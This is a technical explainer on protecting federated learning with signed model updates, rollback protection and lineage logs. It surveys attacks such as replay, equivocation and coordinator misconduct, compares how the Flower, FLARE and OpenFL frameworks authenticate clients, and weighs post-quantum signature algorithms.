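# Signed model updates, rollback protection and lineage logs in federated learning

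## How federated learning exchanges models, and what an attacker can do to the exchange

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold but cannot or will not pool. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result, called an update, to a central server, the coordinator. The coordinator combines the updates into a new global model and sends it to the clients, and the cycle repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced the method for mobile phones, as a way to learn from what people type and photograph without collecting it. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it, often because law or confidentiality keeps them from sharing records.

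In federated learning, clients keep their data and send model updates to a coordinator, which sends models back, so the process depends on the files they exchange. A hospital cannot inspect another hospital's records to check whether the model it received was really trained on them. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that clients must still place some trust in the coordinator. Signed updates, rollback protection and lineage logs raise the question of how much of that trust clients can replace with their own checks.

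### One round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. First, the coordinator selects clients. The clients then download the current global model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The coordinator collects and combines the updates, leaving out stragglers once enough clients have reported. Finally, it applies the combined update to the global model.

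Training on the client is ordinary gradient descent. The client takes a small batch of examples $b$, works out how the error $\ell$ changes with each weight, and moves the weights $w$ a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. It repeats this over all its data, perhaps several times. To combine the results, most systems use federated averaging (FedAvg), the rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed:

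$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ denotes the weights that client $k$ sends back after training from the global model $w_t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total over the $K$ clients in the round. If eight hospitals hold 80,000 scans in total and one holds 20,000 of them, that hospital's weights count for a quarter of the average that becomes the new model.

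The coordinator usually has to trust the $n_k$ that a client reports. If the same hospital reports 60,000 scans instead of 20,000, its share rises from a quarter to a half. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts clients that present a small dataset as a large one among the free-riders, participants who take the shared model and contribute little to it.

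Clients often send only the difference between their new weights and the model they received, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$. The result is the same, because the shares $n_k/n$ add up to one:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

A difference only makes sense relative to the model it started from. If a coordinator adds a difference from round 12 to the model from round 150, the addition succeeds without an error message but produces an unintended model.

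### A few hospitals, or millions of phones

Practitioners distinguish *cross-silo* federated learning, among organisations, from *cross-device* federated learning, among phones and similar devices. Avent and colleagues put the first at 2 to 100 clients and the second at up to ten billion. The type of client matters more here than the number. A hospital is identifiable, takes part in many rounds and can keep records from one round to the next. A phone will probably take part only once in a given training task, and the coordinator has no identifier for addressing it. In each round, 5% or more of the phones routinely drop out.

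A hospital can register a public key, record the newest model it has seen, and expect someone to contact it if its update goes missing, but a phone can do very little of this.

Real hospital federations tend to be small. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing platforms and names one clear exception, the brain-tumour project FeTS, with 71 sites. The German network RACOON has its software in 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training ran across only six of them. The paper's own platform, FLIP, connected two sites, one in Britain and one in Thailand.

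As a realistic example, suppose eight hospitals train a model for reading scans, with one coordinator. The model has 25 million 32-bit weights, so one copy takes up 100 MB. If all eight hospitals take part in each of 200 rounds, they send 1,600 updates, or 160 GB. The coordinator produces 200 global models, which take up 20 GB if it keeps them all.

These institutions know each other, but they do not necessarily trust each other. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on such projects, and trust between the parties came up as one of the obstacles. The proposed remedies were a central coordinator and legal contracts. But enforcing a contract requires evidence of a breach, and a coordinator's own log files are weak evidence of whether the coordinator committed one.

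*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now trains models for its Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing model updates, and only approved programs inside protected hardware on the server can decrypt the data. This design has no client updates to sign, so a phone's owner depends on checks of the server's code instead.

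An older objection to signing updates in a phone fleet is that it takes away some of the privacy that federated learning was supposed to give phone owners. McMahan and colleagues noted that averaging updates does not require knowing who sent them, so phones could send theirs through an anonymity network such as Tor, and that the coordinator has no reason to keep an update after applying it. A signature identifies the sender, and a lineage record, which lists what went into a model version, may keep that identity for years. The objection matters less for eight hospitals with a contract between them, because they lose little by being identified.

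### The basic tools

A cryptographic *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing even one of the 25 million weights produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make finding two files with the same hash infeasible. Two hospitals can therefore check that they have the same model by reading their hashes to each other over the telephone. A hash alone doesn't protect a file, because anyone who changes the file can compute a new hash to go with it.

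A *digital signature* closes that gap. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. An auditor can repeat the check years later without the signer's help.

A *message authentication code* does a similar job with one secret key that the sender and receiver share, and it is faster to compute. But either side could have produced the code, so it cannot prove which of them did. A hospital accused of sending a bad update can answer that the coordinator made the code.

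*TLS*, the protocol behind secure web addresses, encrypts a connection and detects any change to the data in transit. Normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does too. The protection ends when the connection closes, and TLS leaves nothing attached to a received file that a third party could check.

*Secure aggregation* lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. In the most common form, clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose one hospital wants to send 5 and another 3, and they have agreed on the mask 9. The first adds the mask and sends 14, the second subtracts it and sends −6, and the coordinator gets the correct total of 8 without learning either number. However, this also means the coordinator cannot inspect individual updates for anything suspicious.

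A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor designed to run code without letting the machine's own administrator read the code's memory or interfere with what it does. Avent and colleagues warned that secrets can leak through side channels such as timing, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of TEEs has known limitations.

*Attestation* lets a TEE's users find out what is running inside it. The hardware signs a hash of the code and its starting state, together with a fresh random number from the user, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. A valid attestation identifies the program, but somebody has to read the source code to find out whether the program does what its operator promises.

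### Who can attack, and how

Avent and colleagues define a malicious client or coordinator as whoever controls the machine, whether they are authorized to or broke in. An attack "by the coordinator" can therefore come from someone who has hacked an honest university's server.

**The network attacker** sits between client and coordinator, for instance on a compromised router. On an unprotected connection, the attacker can change an update in transit (alteration), send one in a hospital's name (impersonation), or record a genuine update and resend it later (replay). Mutual TLS prevents all three on the wire and keeps the attacker from reading the traffic, but the attacker can still block it (omission).

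An attacker can damage the global model by dropping clients' updates, even though the coordinator can still average the rest. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) reports a text-classification task in which dropping the updates of just 5 well-chosen clients cut accuracy on one class of texts from 87% to 17%. To choose which clients to block, the attacker joins as a client, receives the global model each round and measures how much the model's error on the target class has fallen. If the traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can score each client's update separately. If it is encrypted, the attacker can see only who took part, so it credits the improvement to everyone in that round and averages over many rounds to identify the most useful clients.

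That calculation works only if the set of participants changes between rounds. In the eight-hospital federation, every hospital takes part in every round, so all eight averages are equal. The coordinator would also notice a missing update immediately, whereas one is much easier to hide in a fleet of phones, where devices routinely drop out. However, an attacker who already knows which hospital treats the rare cases doesn't need the calculation.

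**The storage operator** is easy to overlook. Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, trained a model on children's CT scans from Utrecht and Heidelberg. Firewalls prevented a direct connection, so the Heidelberg client uploaded its weights to SURFdrive, a cloud storage service. A stand-in client inside the Utrecht network fetched them and passed them to the server. The global model went back the same way. The final training ran for 1,000 epochs at five epochs per round, which makes 200 such exchanges.

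Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with these files. But anyone who runs a store like this, or steals a password to it, could alter a file, withhold it or replace it with an older version, and encrypting the connections to and from the store would not detect any of this. A coordinator's own storage carries the same risk. The hub in Garcia-Dias and colleagues' platform, for example, keeps its checkpoints (saved copies of the model) in a cloud object store.

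In a *rollback attack*, an attacker makes a party accept an older, validly signed model or an older saved state as the current one. The attacker doesn't need to forge a signature or steal a key, because the old file's signature is genuine. Sometimes a federation deliberately returns to an earlier model after finding a fault in the newer one. This authorised *reversion* can involve exactly the same file as in an attack, so a client needs evidence of who decided to revert.

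A client can replay updates too. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) considers a client that submits a valid update from an earlier round as if it were new. A client can also pose as another client, or as several at once to gain more weight in the average. The usual defense is to sign other information along with the update. In *iGRAIL* (2026), a design for hospital federations, each institution signs the hash of its update together with its identity, the round and a one-time number, and a program on a blockchain rejects any submission that is stale or already used.

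A harmful update from a legitimate client passes all of those checks. The hospital, or an intruder on its training machine, can train on falsified labels or edit the weights directly, then produce a valid signature for the result. In an average of eight equally weighted hospitals, each update counts for one eighth, so an attacker sends a change eight times as large as the intended shift in the global model. This report covers experiments with such poisoning alongside the methods for checking training. The signature still identifies which hospital to ask about the update.

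**The coordinator** has the widest choice of attacks. It can leave out a hospital's update and claim that it arrived too late. It can send out an old model as the new one. It can also publish and sign a model that is not the average of the updates, and a client that sees only its own update and the result cannot recompute the average to check.

The coordinator also sends the training program with the model, so a corrupted coordinator may be able to access the hospitals' machines. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite an August 2026 security advisory for the client software of MONAI, a medical-imaging toolkit that several federated learning frameworks can run. The client loads any component named in the configuration file without checking it against a list of permitted ones, so a compromised server can run arbitrary code on the client. The program and its configuration therefore need the same protection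 as the weights.

The coordinator can *equivocate*, which means showing different models or records to different parties while presenting them as the same. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a malicious server can use equivocation to get around secure aggregation. The server sends the real model to one target client and sends every other client a version altered so that training on it produces a gradient of zero. The clients mask their updates and the masks cancel as usual, so the server sees only the total, but that total is now the target's update because all the others are zero. An attacker can often reconstruct much of the training data from a single client's update.

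With eight hospitals, seven would contribute nothing and the sum would reveal the eighth's update. Adding more clients would not prevent this, and neither would a better aggregation protocol, since the protocol already computes the sum correctly. The coordinator's signature would not help either, because it would be valid on both versions of the model. The clients have to check that they all received the same model. *Flamingo* (2023) has each client mix the hash of its model into the random seed that generates its masks, so that the masks cancel only if the models agree.

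An aggregator can also send out conflicting lists of who took part in a round, which can expose individual updates just as conflicting models can. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), another secure-aggregation protocol, guards against this attack.

The table sets each attack against the measure that addresses it.

| Attack | Who can commit it | Does TLS stop it? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration of an update or model | Network attacker, storage operator, coordinator | Only on the network | Signatures by clients and coordinator |
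| Impersonation of a client | Network attacker, another client | Only mutual TLS, and only for the connection | A registered key for each participant |
| Replay of an old update | Client, storage operator, coordinator | Only on the network | Context binding: job, round, sender and base model in what the client signs |
| Rollback of the global model | Coordinator, storage operator | No | Signed version numbers, which clients remember |
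| Rollback of the coordinator's saved state | Storage operator, server administrator | No | A counter or record outside the attacker's reach |
| Equivocation | Coordinator, storage operator | No | Comparison of hashes between clients; a transparency log |
| Omission of an update | Network attacker, storage operator, coordinator | No | Receipts and a published list of included updates, which reveal the gap but do not fill it |
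| A global model that is not the average | Coordinator | No | Cryptographic proof of the sum, or aggregation in a TEE |
| Harmful update from a legitimate client | Client, or whoever controls its machine | No | Checks on the update's content; a lineage record to trace and undo it |

Researchers have worked on some of these rows more than others. *SoK*, a 2026 review of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, covers 13 systems that rely on zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs) or on TEEs. Ten of them let others verify that the coordinator combined the updates correctly. Three prevent equivocation, two let others check which updates the coordinator admitted, and one guards against replay. Yet the reviewers rate protection against replay and equivocation as the easiest to build, and correct aggregation as one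 of the hardest. Their sample excludes systems that use plain signatures, so protection in practice may be somewhat better than these counts suggest.

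## Giving each participant a key, and what current frameworks check

Anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second and sign files with it. The coordinator therefore learns very little from a valid signature until somebody has established which hospital the public key belongs to and that nobody else holds the private key. This step, called enrolment, happens before the first round, largely by email and telephone. If it goes wrong, every later signature check can succeed while the coordinator attributes the update to the wrong party.

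### Enrolling a hospital

To keep track of keys, a federation can have its coordinator hold a list of the public keys it accepts, or have a *certification authority* (CA) give each participant a certificate. The *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines a certificate as data that contains the owner's public key and is signed by the CA. With certificates, a hospital needs only the CA's public key to check the other participants' keys.

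OpenFL, an open-source framework for federations of institutions, has a manual procedure for issuing certificates, described in its *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*. An engineer at the hospital runs a command on the training machine. The command creates a private key, which stays on that machine, and a signing request, a small file with the public key and the hospital's name. It also prints a hash. The engineer sends the request to whoever runs the CA. That person then phones the engineer, who reads the hash aloud. If it matches, the CA signs the request and returns a certificate.

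OpenFL's developers describe the phone call as the root of trust. Without it, someone who intercepts the email could swap in a request with their own public key, and the CA would certify the intruder as the hospital. The caller should take the number from the contract or the hospital's switchboard, because an intruder could just as easily put a false number in the email. The call also doesn't establish whether this engineer may enrol a machine for the hospital, so the consortium agreement should name the people who can.

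In a quicker method, the CA operator generates a token that works for 24 hours and sends it to the hospital, whose machine automatically exchanges it for a certificate. Nobody compares hashes, so anyone who obtains the token within those 24 hours could get a certificate in the hospital's name. Under OpenFL's instructions, operators should send the token over a secure channel.

Certificates from this route last one year. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a leaked key if nobody notices the leak, and it makes the federation check once a year that the hospital still takes part. A long training job needs a renewal date before the certificate expires, or the hospital will drop out partway through.

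A hospital that leaves the project or loses its key must lose access sooner than that. Removing a key from a list is simple. In Flower, another open-source framework, the operator unregisters the client with one command. Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* warns that this is permanent, so the client needs a new key pair to return. Revoking a certificate takes more care because the certificate doesn't change. Whoever checks it must also consult an up-to-date list of revoked certificates, and a server that skips this step will keep accepting a stolen certificate until it expires. The federation should keep old public keys and the dates they were valid, since it will need them to check signatures made before the revocation.

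### When the coordinator holds the keys

NVIDIA's framework FLARE handles enrolment for the hospitals. In the standard set-up in NVIDIA's security overview, a project administrator runs a tool that creates a root CA and then a "startup kit" for each participant. The kit contains the root certificate and the participant's own certificate and private key. The administrator sends the kits by file transfer or email, or the participants download them from a web dashboard. The certificates expire after 360 days.

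The hospital only has to unpack the kit and start the software, but the administrator has had a copy of every hospital's private key, and so has any mail server that kept the message. This may be acceptable for an encrypted connection between parties who trust the administrator, but it makes a signature nearly useless as evidence of who signed. NIST defines non-repudiation as assurance, verifiable by a third party, that data came from a specific entity in possession of the private key. If two entities have possessed the key, the signature can't show which of them used it. The administrator may well have deleted the copies, but can't prove it.

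The kit can also change on its way to the hospital. NVIDIA's overview describes each kit as protected by the root CA's signature. According to the developers' comments in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.signature*, however, the current tool signs kits only for confidential computing (where the software runs in a TEE) and homomorphic encryption (arithmetic on encrypted numbers). The developers leave ordinary kits unsigned because they consider mutual TLS the trust anchor there, and reason that a signature would add no security and would prevent sites from adjusting their local configuration.

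That holds if the kit arrives intact, but the hospital's side of mutual TLS depends on the root certificate inside it. An attacker who replaces that certificate and the server's address can direct the hospital to a false server, and the connection will pass every check. A hospital that receives an ordinary kit by email would do well to compare its hash with the administrator's by telephone, as in OpenFL's procedure.

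Flower's example code includes a script that creates the keys for the server and all clients in one directory. Flower says this is fine for prototyping but advises real projects to follow their own organisation's standards.

According to OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview*, the organisation that hosts the aggregator, OpenFL's name for the coordinator, usually also runs the CA. If every hospital makes its own key, this organisation never sees the private keys. But it can still generate a second key pair, certify it in a hospital's name and sign an update with it, and an outside auditor would find nothing wrong with the certificate. The hospital could respond by showing which public key it really enrolled, provided that somebody other than the coordinator kept a record.

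As a cheap precaution, eight hospitals can print the hashes of their public keys in an annex to the contract they all sign. They could also confirm the hashes by telephone, which takes 28 calls if every pair of hospitals does so. A larger federation may prefer to pay an outside CA that has no stake in the training.

A coordinator that controls enrolment can also invent participants, which undermines secure aggregation. Suppose seven of the eight "hospitals" in a round are programs that the coordinator runs. The coordinator then knows seven of the eight updates and can subtract them from the sum to get the real hospital's update. Real hospitals would probably notice strange names on a list that they all hold, but phone owners have no such list.

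### What Flower, FLARE and OpenFL authenticate

All three frameworks can establish who is connecting. They differ in what the client signs to prove it.

In **Flower**, each client (a "SuperNode") signs the current time with its private key and sends the signed timestamp with its request. The server (the "SuperLink") checks the signature and the time, which stops someone without the key from posing as the client or reusing an old request. But in the automatic mode, which needs no configuration, the server accepts any key, so anyone who can reach it can join, even under several keys at once. The signature then shows only that a request comes from the same key holder as earlier ones. To restrict access, the operator must start the server with a special option, register each client's public key and use TLS.

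Flower previously used a message authentication code instead of a signature. According to the version 1.9 edition of Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*, the client and server each derived the same secret from their key pairs, and the client used it to compute the code over the message. The code covered the message's content, but the server could also have computed it. Only the client can make the newer signature, but it covers the timestamp and not the content.

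**FLARE**'s login is more elaborate because its clients may connect through proxies or relays, and the TLS connection that reaches the server may then belong to the proxy. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.private.fed.authenticator* sets out the exchange. The client sends a random number. The server returns its certificate, its own random number, and a signature over the client's number and the server's name. The client checks these, signs the server's number together with the client's name, and sends the signature with its certificate. Each side has then shown that it holds its private key, and neither can pass by replaying an earlier login.

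The server then issues a token, and signs the token and the client's name with its own private key. The client attaches its name, the token and the server's signature to the header of every later message. NVIDIA's overview calls this TLS "with signed messages", which is easy to misread because the signature covers only the name and token and is the same in every message. It would still be valid if someone changed all 25 million weights in the message body.

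Anyone who holds a token like this can use it, and NVIDIA tells sites never to share theirs. As a safeguard, the current code can reject a message if its stated origin doesn't match the one the client registered. The developers note that the login doesn't check whether certificates have expired, because the TLS connection already does. In one-way TLS, though, the client presents no certificate for the connection, so an expired client certificate might still work at login. A federation that uses this mode should test for this.

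**OpenFL** relies on mutual TLS alone and opens a new connection for each request and its response. The client sends its results as named arrays of numbers, which it does not sign. Projects that consider their network trustworthy can turn TLS off, but this removes the only check of the other party's identity.

| | Flower | FLARE | OpenFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client signs | A timestamp, with each request | The server's random number and its own name, at login | The TLS handshake, for each connection |
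| Who may join | Anyone in automatic mode; otherwise registered keys | Holders of a certificate from the project's CA | Holders of a certificate from the project's CA |
| Who creates the client's key | The site, or a script for prototypes | The project administrator, in the standard set-up | The site |
| What protects the update in transit | TLS | TLS, or the site's own secure network | TLS |

None of these mechanisms leaves a client's signature on the update. Nobody needs the signature while training runs smoothly, but its absence matters when people disagree later.

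Suppose the shared model becomes worse at recognising fractures around round 140, and the coordinator finds a badly distorted update in its archive under one hospital's name. The hospital denies having sent it. With Flower, the coordinator can at best produce a signed timestamp showing that the hospital's client made a request that day. With FLARE it has a token that it signed itself, and with OpenFL it has a line in its own log. Even a complete recording of the TLS connection wouldn't prove that the hospital sent the update, because after the handshake both ends protect the data with the same session keys, so the server could have fabricated the client's half.

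All of this evidence fits the coordinator's account, but it fits equally well with an intruder having altered the file on the coordinator's server after it arrived. The hospital's evidence is no stronger, because its own copy of the update is also unsigned. A mediator would have to decide between the logs of two organisations, one of which may have had a break-in.

A federation can address this gap without waiting for the frameworks. FLARE, for example, lets each site run its own code, called filters, on whatever it sends out, and a filter looks like a natural place to add a signature. But the site has to create the signing key itself, because a hospital that signed with the key from a standard startup kit would still have the same excuse as before.

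### Phones: keys without names

Comparing hashes by telephone is impractical with ten million phone owners. An app could instead generate a key pair at installation and register the public key automatically, but a fraudster with one computer could then register ten thousand keys. The key would also be a permanent pseudonym that lets the coordinator link every update the phone sends. Attackers can often reconstruct training data from an update, so a series of linked updates could reveal a good deal about one person, even without a name.

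*Device attestation* makes it harder for a fraudster to create fake clients. The phone's secure hardware signs a statement that the device is genuine and is running an unmodified copy of the app, and the signature can be traced back to the manufacturer. Android and iOS both offer such services. Each fake client then requires a real phone, or a way to defeat the protection on one, which makes a large attack more expensive but not impossible. The attestation may identify the phone, although manufacturers can reduce this risk by giving many devices the same attestation key. It does not show whether the phone trained on honest data.

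*Anonymous tokens* separate permission to take part from identity. They rest on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature algorithm, an issuer has a public key $(n, e)$ and a private exponent $d$. The phone picks a random token $t$ and a random blinding number $r$, and sends the issuer

$$H(t)\, r^{e} \bmod n,$$

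where $H$ is a hash function. The issuer checks that the phone qualifies, for instance by its attestation, and raises the number to the power $d$. Because $r^{ed} = r \bmod n$, the result is

$$\left(H(t)\, r^{e}\right)^{d} = H(t)^{d}\, r \bmod n.$$

The phone divides by $r$ and gets $H(t)^d$, an ordinary signature on a token that the issuer has never seen. It later sends the token and signature with its update. The coordinator checks the signature and records $t$ so that nobody can reuse the token. If the issuer grants each phone one token per round, no phone gets two votes. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised such tokens in 2024 under the name Privacy Pass.

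A random token isn't tied to the update, so someone between the phone and the coordinator could attach it to a different update. The phone can prevent this by generating a single-use key pair, using the public key as $t$, and signing the update with the private key. The coordinator can then tell that an admitted phone sent this exact update, without learning which phone.

This deliberately weakens accountability. If an update turns out to be harmful, the coordinator can discard it but can't exclude the phone that sent it or find that phone's other updates. Anonymity also requires phones to send their updates through a relay that hides their network addresses, and to check that they all see the same issuer key. An issuer that gave each phone a different key could recognise every token, which is the same kind of equivocation as sending phones different models.

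### Choosing a signature algorithm

Ed25519 is commonly used to sign software and messages. It is fast and its keys and signatures are very small, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it. The main replacement is ML-DSA, which has larger keys and signatures and which NIST standardised in August 2024 as FIPS 204.

Ed25519 belongs to a family named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. In the simple form that NIST uses to explain the idea, the private key is a number $x$ and the public key is $y = g^x$, in a group where computing $x$ from $g^x$ is infeasible. The signer picks a random $r$ and commits to it by computing $g^r$. A hash of this commitment and the message gives a number $c$, the challenge. The signer answers with $s = r - cx$, and the verifier checks that

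$$g^{s} y^{c} = g^{r - cx}\, g^{xc} = g^{r}.$$

Only someone who knows $x$ can produce the right answer for a challenge $c$ they couldn't choose, and since $c$ depends on the message, the signature is valid only for that message. A quantum computer could recover $x$ from $y$ using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm.

ML-DSA replaces powers with matrices. The private key consists of two matrices with small entries, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and the public key of a matrix $A$ and the product $T = A S_1 + S_2$. The signer commits to $Ay$ for a random small vector $y$, derives a challenge $c$ by hashing as before, and answers with $z = y + S_1 c$. The verifier computes

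$$Az - Tc = Ay + A S_1 c - A S_1 c - S_2 c = Ay - S_2 c,$$

which differs from the commitment only by the small term $S_2 c$. To find the private key, an attacker would have to solve a system of linear equations in which every equation is slightly off. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this at the sizes in the standard, even on a quantum computer. The standard adds a step in which the signer throws away any $z$ that would give away something about $S_1$ and starts again with a new $y$.

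The matrices make the files larger. The table gives the sizes for the three ML-DSA variants in FIPS 204, as listed in Project Eleven's *ML-DSA*, and the total for the 1,600 updates in the example of eight hospitals and 200 rounds.

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | 1,600 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 0.10 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3.87 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 5.29 MB |
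| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 7.40 MB |

A signature in the strongest variant is 72 times as long as an Ed25519 signature. But these longer signatures total only 7.4 MB, which is less than 0.005% of the 160 GB of updates.

Commey and Crosby (2025), in *PQS-BFL*, measured the speed of ML-DSA in a running federated system. They trained small models with 3 to 30 simulated clients on a desktop computer, and each client signed the hash of its update in each of 50 rounds. ML-DSA-65 took about 0.65 milliseconds to sign and 0.53 to verify, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm of the same generation as Ed25519. At that speed, signing and verifying all 1,600 updates in the hospital example would take about two seconds. Hashing a 100 MB update takes considerably longer than signing the hash, and a hospital has to hash the update whichever signature algorithm it uses.

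The signatures made no real difference to accuracy. In recognising handwritten digits, the models reached 99.19% with ML-DSA, 99.07% with ECDSA and 99.32% with no signatures. A round took 9.0 seconds with ML-DSA and 8.1 with ECDSA, but the signature operations of three clients account for only about four milliseconds of that. Most of the difference probably comes from the blockchain that Commey and Crosby used to check the signatures.

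Their blockchain cost figures deserve less confidence. They simulated the chain on the same computer and estimated the processing fee for an ML-DSA check, because the chain had no built-in function for it. They report a fee about nine times that of ECDSA. But the reported fee per client is inversely proportional to the number of clients, so 30 clients together cost exactly as much as 3, which wouldn't happen with real transactions. A federation that checks signatures on an ordinary server pays no such fees.

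Signature size matters more when the update is small. The digit model has about 21,800 weights, or 87 kB at 32 bits each, and an ML-DSA-65 signature adds nearly 4% to that. Signature size also matters if the federation stores signatures on a blockchain, where users pay by the byte.

### Weaknesses in today's cryptography, and the deadline for replacing it

In October 2026 NIST published its final timetable for retiring algorithms that a quantum computer could break. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), the list includes RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA, the family Ed25519 belongs to. NIST will deprecate them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that an organisation may still use a deprecated algorithm after assessing the risk, but may not use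 a disallowed one for the purpose in question. The most sensitive US federal systems must have quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. Most hospitals don't fall under these rules, but their software suppliers will follow them.

That timetable is already out of date. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before.

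A federation therefore can't tell from the announcement whether its algorithm is affected. Two days earlier, NIST had announced that it would bring its deadlines forward, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports, but it gave no new dates. This is a strong reason not to rely on Ed25519 alone if a project is choosing an algorithm now and its records should still count as evidence in ten years.

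On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, which the 5 December announcement describes as unrelated to the newer weaknesses. The attack is much slower than known attacks at the sizes in use, and beats them only at far larger sizes. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic still rates ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in this branch of mathematics. A review group of 21 independent cryptographers recommended going ahead with the change to post-quantum algorithms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the group also advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine algorithms that rest on different mathematics, and make each algorithm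 easy to replace.

All three are practical for hospitals. A client can sign each update with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-87, and the coordinator can require both signatures to be valid, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. The two signatures total 4,691 bytes per update, or 7.5 MB over the whole training. A more cautious federation could replace Ed25519 with SPHINCS+, a post-quantum algorithm that depends only on hash functions. Commey and Crosby measured 132 milliseconds and 7,856 bytes per signature for one of its variants. With ML-DSA-87, the signatures for all 1,600 updates would take up about 20 MB, and signing would take less than four minutes in total across all eight hospitals and 200 rounds.

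The certificates will probably take longer to change than the update signatures. FLARE's startup kits use 2048-bit keys, a length typical of RSA, and Flower's clients use elliptic-curve keys. Replacing these keys depends on the frameworks, the TLS libraries beneath them and any proxies the hospitals have installed. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to inventory every place where a system depends on public-key algorithms and signatures, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A hospital federation's inventory should also cover the CA's root key, since anyone who can forge the CA's signature can enrol as any hospital.

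## Signing and checking a client's update

Flower, FLARE and OpenFL don't sign clients' updates, but a federation can add signatures once every hospital has its own key. The obvious method is to hash the update and sign the hash. *Securing Federated Learning with Control-Flow Attestation* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) describes a system that does this, in which the server checks each signature before applying federated averaging.

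If anyone changes a weight after the client signs an update, the signature check fails. But the signature covers only the weights, so it is just as valid next week or in a different project, and anyone who kept a copy of the update can submit it again. The client also doesn't sign the size of its dataset, so anyone who can edit the message can change how much the update counts.

Context binding fixes both problems. The client signs a short message that contains the hash of the update and the circumstances in which the update is valid.

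### What the client signs

The table shows such a message from hospital 3 in round 40 of the eight-hospital example. For each field, it lists an attack that could succeed if the message left that field out.

| Field | Example | Attack if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Update hash | Hash of the 100 MB file | Replace the weights and keep the signature |
| Client | Hospital 3, adult scans | Count one update twice, if the hospital uses the same key for a second client with children's scans |
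| Job | Fracture model | Submit the update to another job that started from the same pretrained model |
| Round | 40 | Resubmit a harmful update after the federation has gone back to the model it started from |
| Base model hash | Hash of the model from round 39 | Give the hospital an old model to train, so that the coordinator adds the difference to the wrong one |
| Configuration hash | Hash of the training program and settings | Raise the learning rate in the file that the hospital downloads, without leaving a trace |
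| Sample count | 20,000 | Change it to 60,000, which doubles the hospital's share of the average |
| Nonce | 16 random bytes | Bring back a faulty update after the hospital has corrected it in the same round |

The signed fields overlap in the replays they help detect. The base model changes in nearly every round, so its hash alone would expose most replays. This check fails if the federation discovers a harmful update in round 40 and returns to the model from round 39. The harmful update started from that model, so its base hash is correct again. A complete list of used nonces would still catch the replay, but an auditor who checks the signature three years later may not have that list and needs the message itself to show what the update was for.

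Letting the server choose the nonce, or one-time number, can prevent attacks that a check for reused nonces misses. *iGRAIL* rejects any nonce it has seen before, but an attacker can still deliver an upload late. Suppose hospital 3 uploads an update, finds that some scans had the wrong labels, and uploads a corrected version in the same round. An attacker who held back the first upload can deliver it after the correction, because its nonce is still unused. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, the server sends each client a fresh random challenge every round, and the client signs it along with the update. A server that works this way can cancel the old challenge when it issues a new one for the correction, and then reject the delayed upload.

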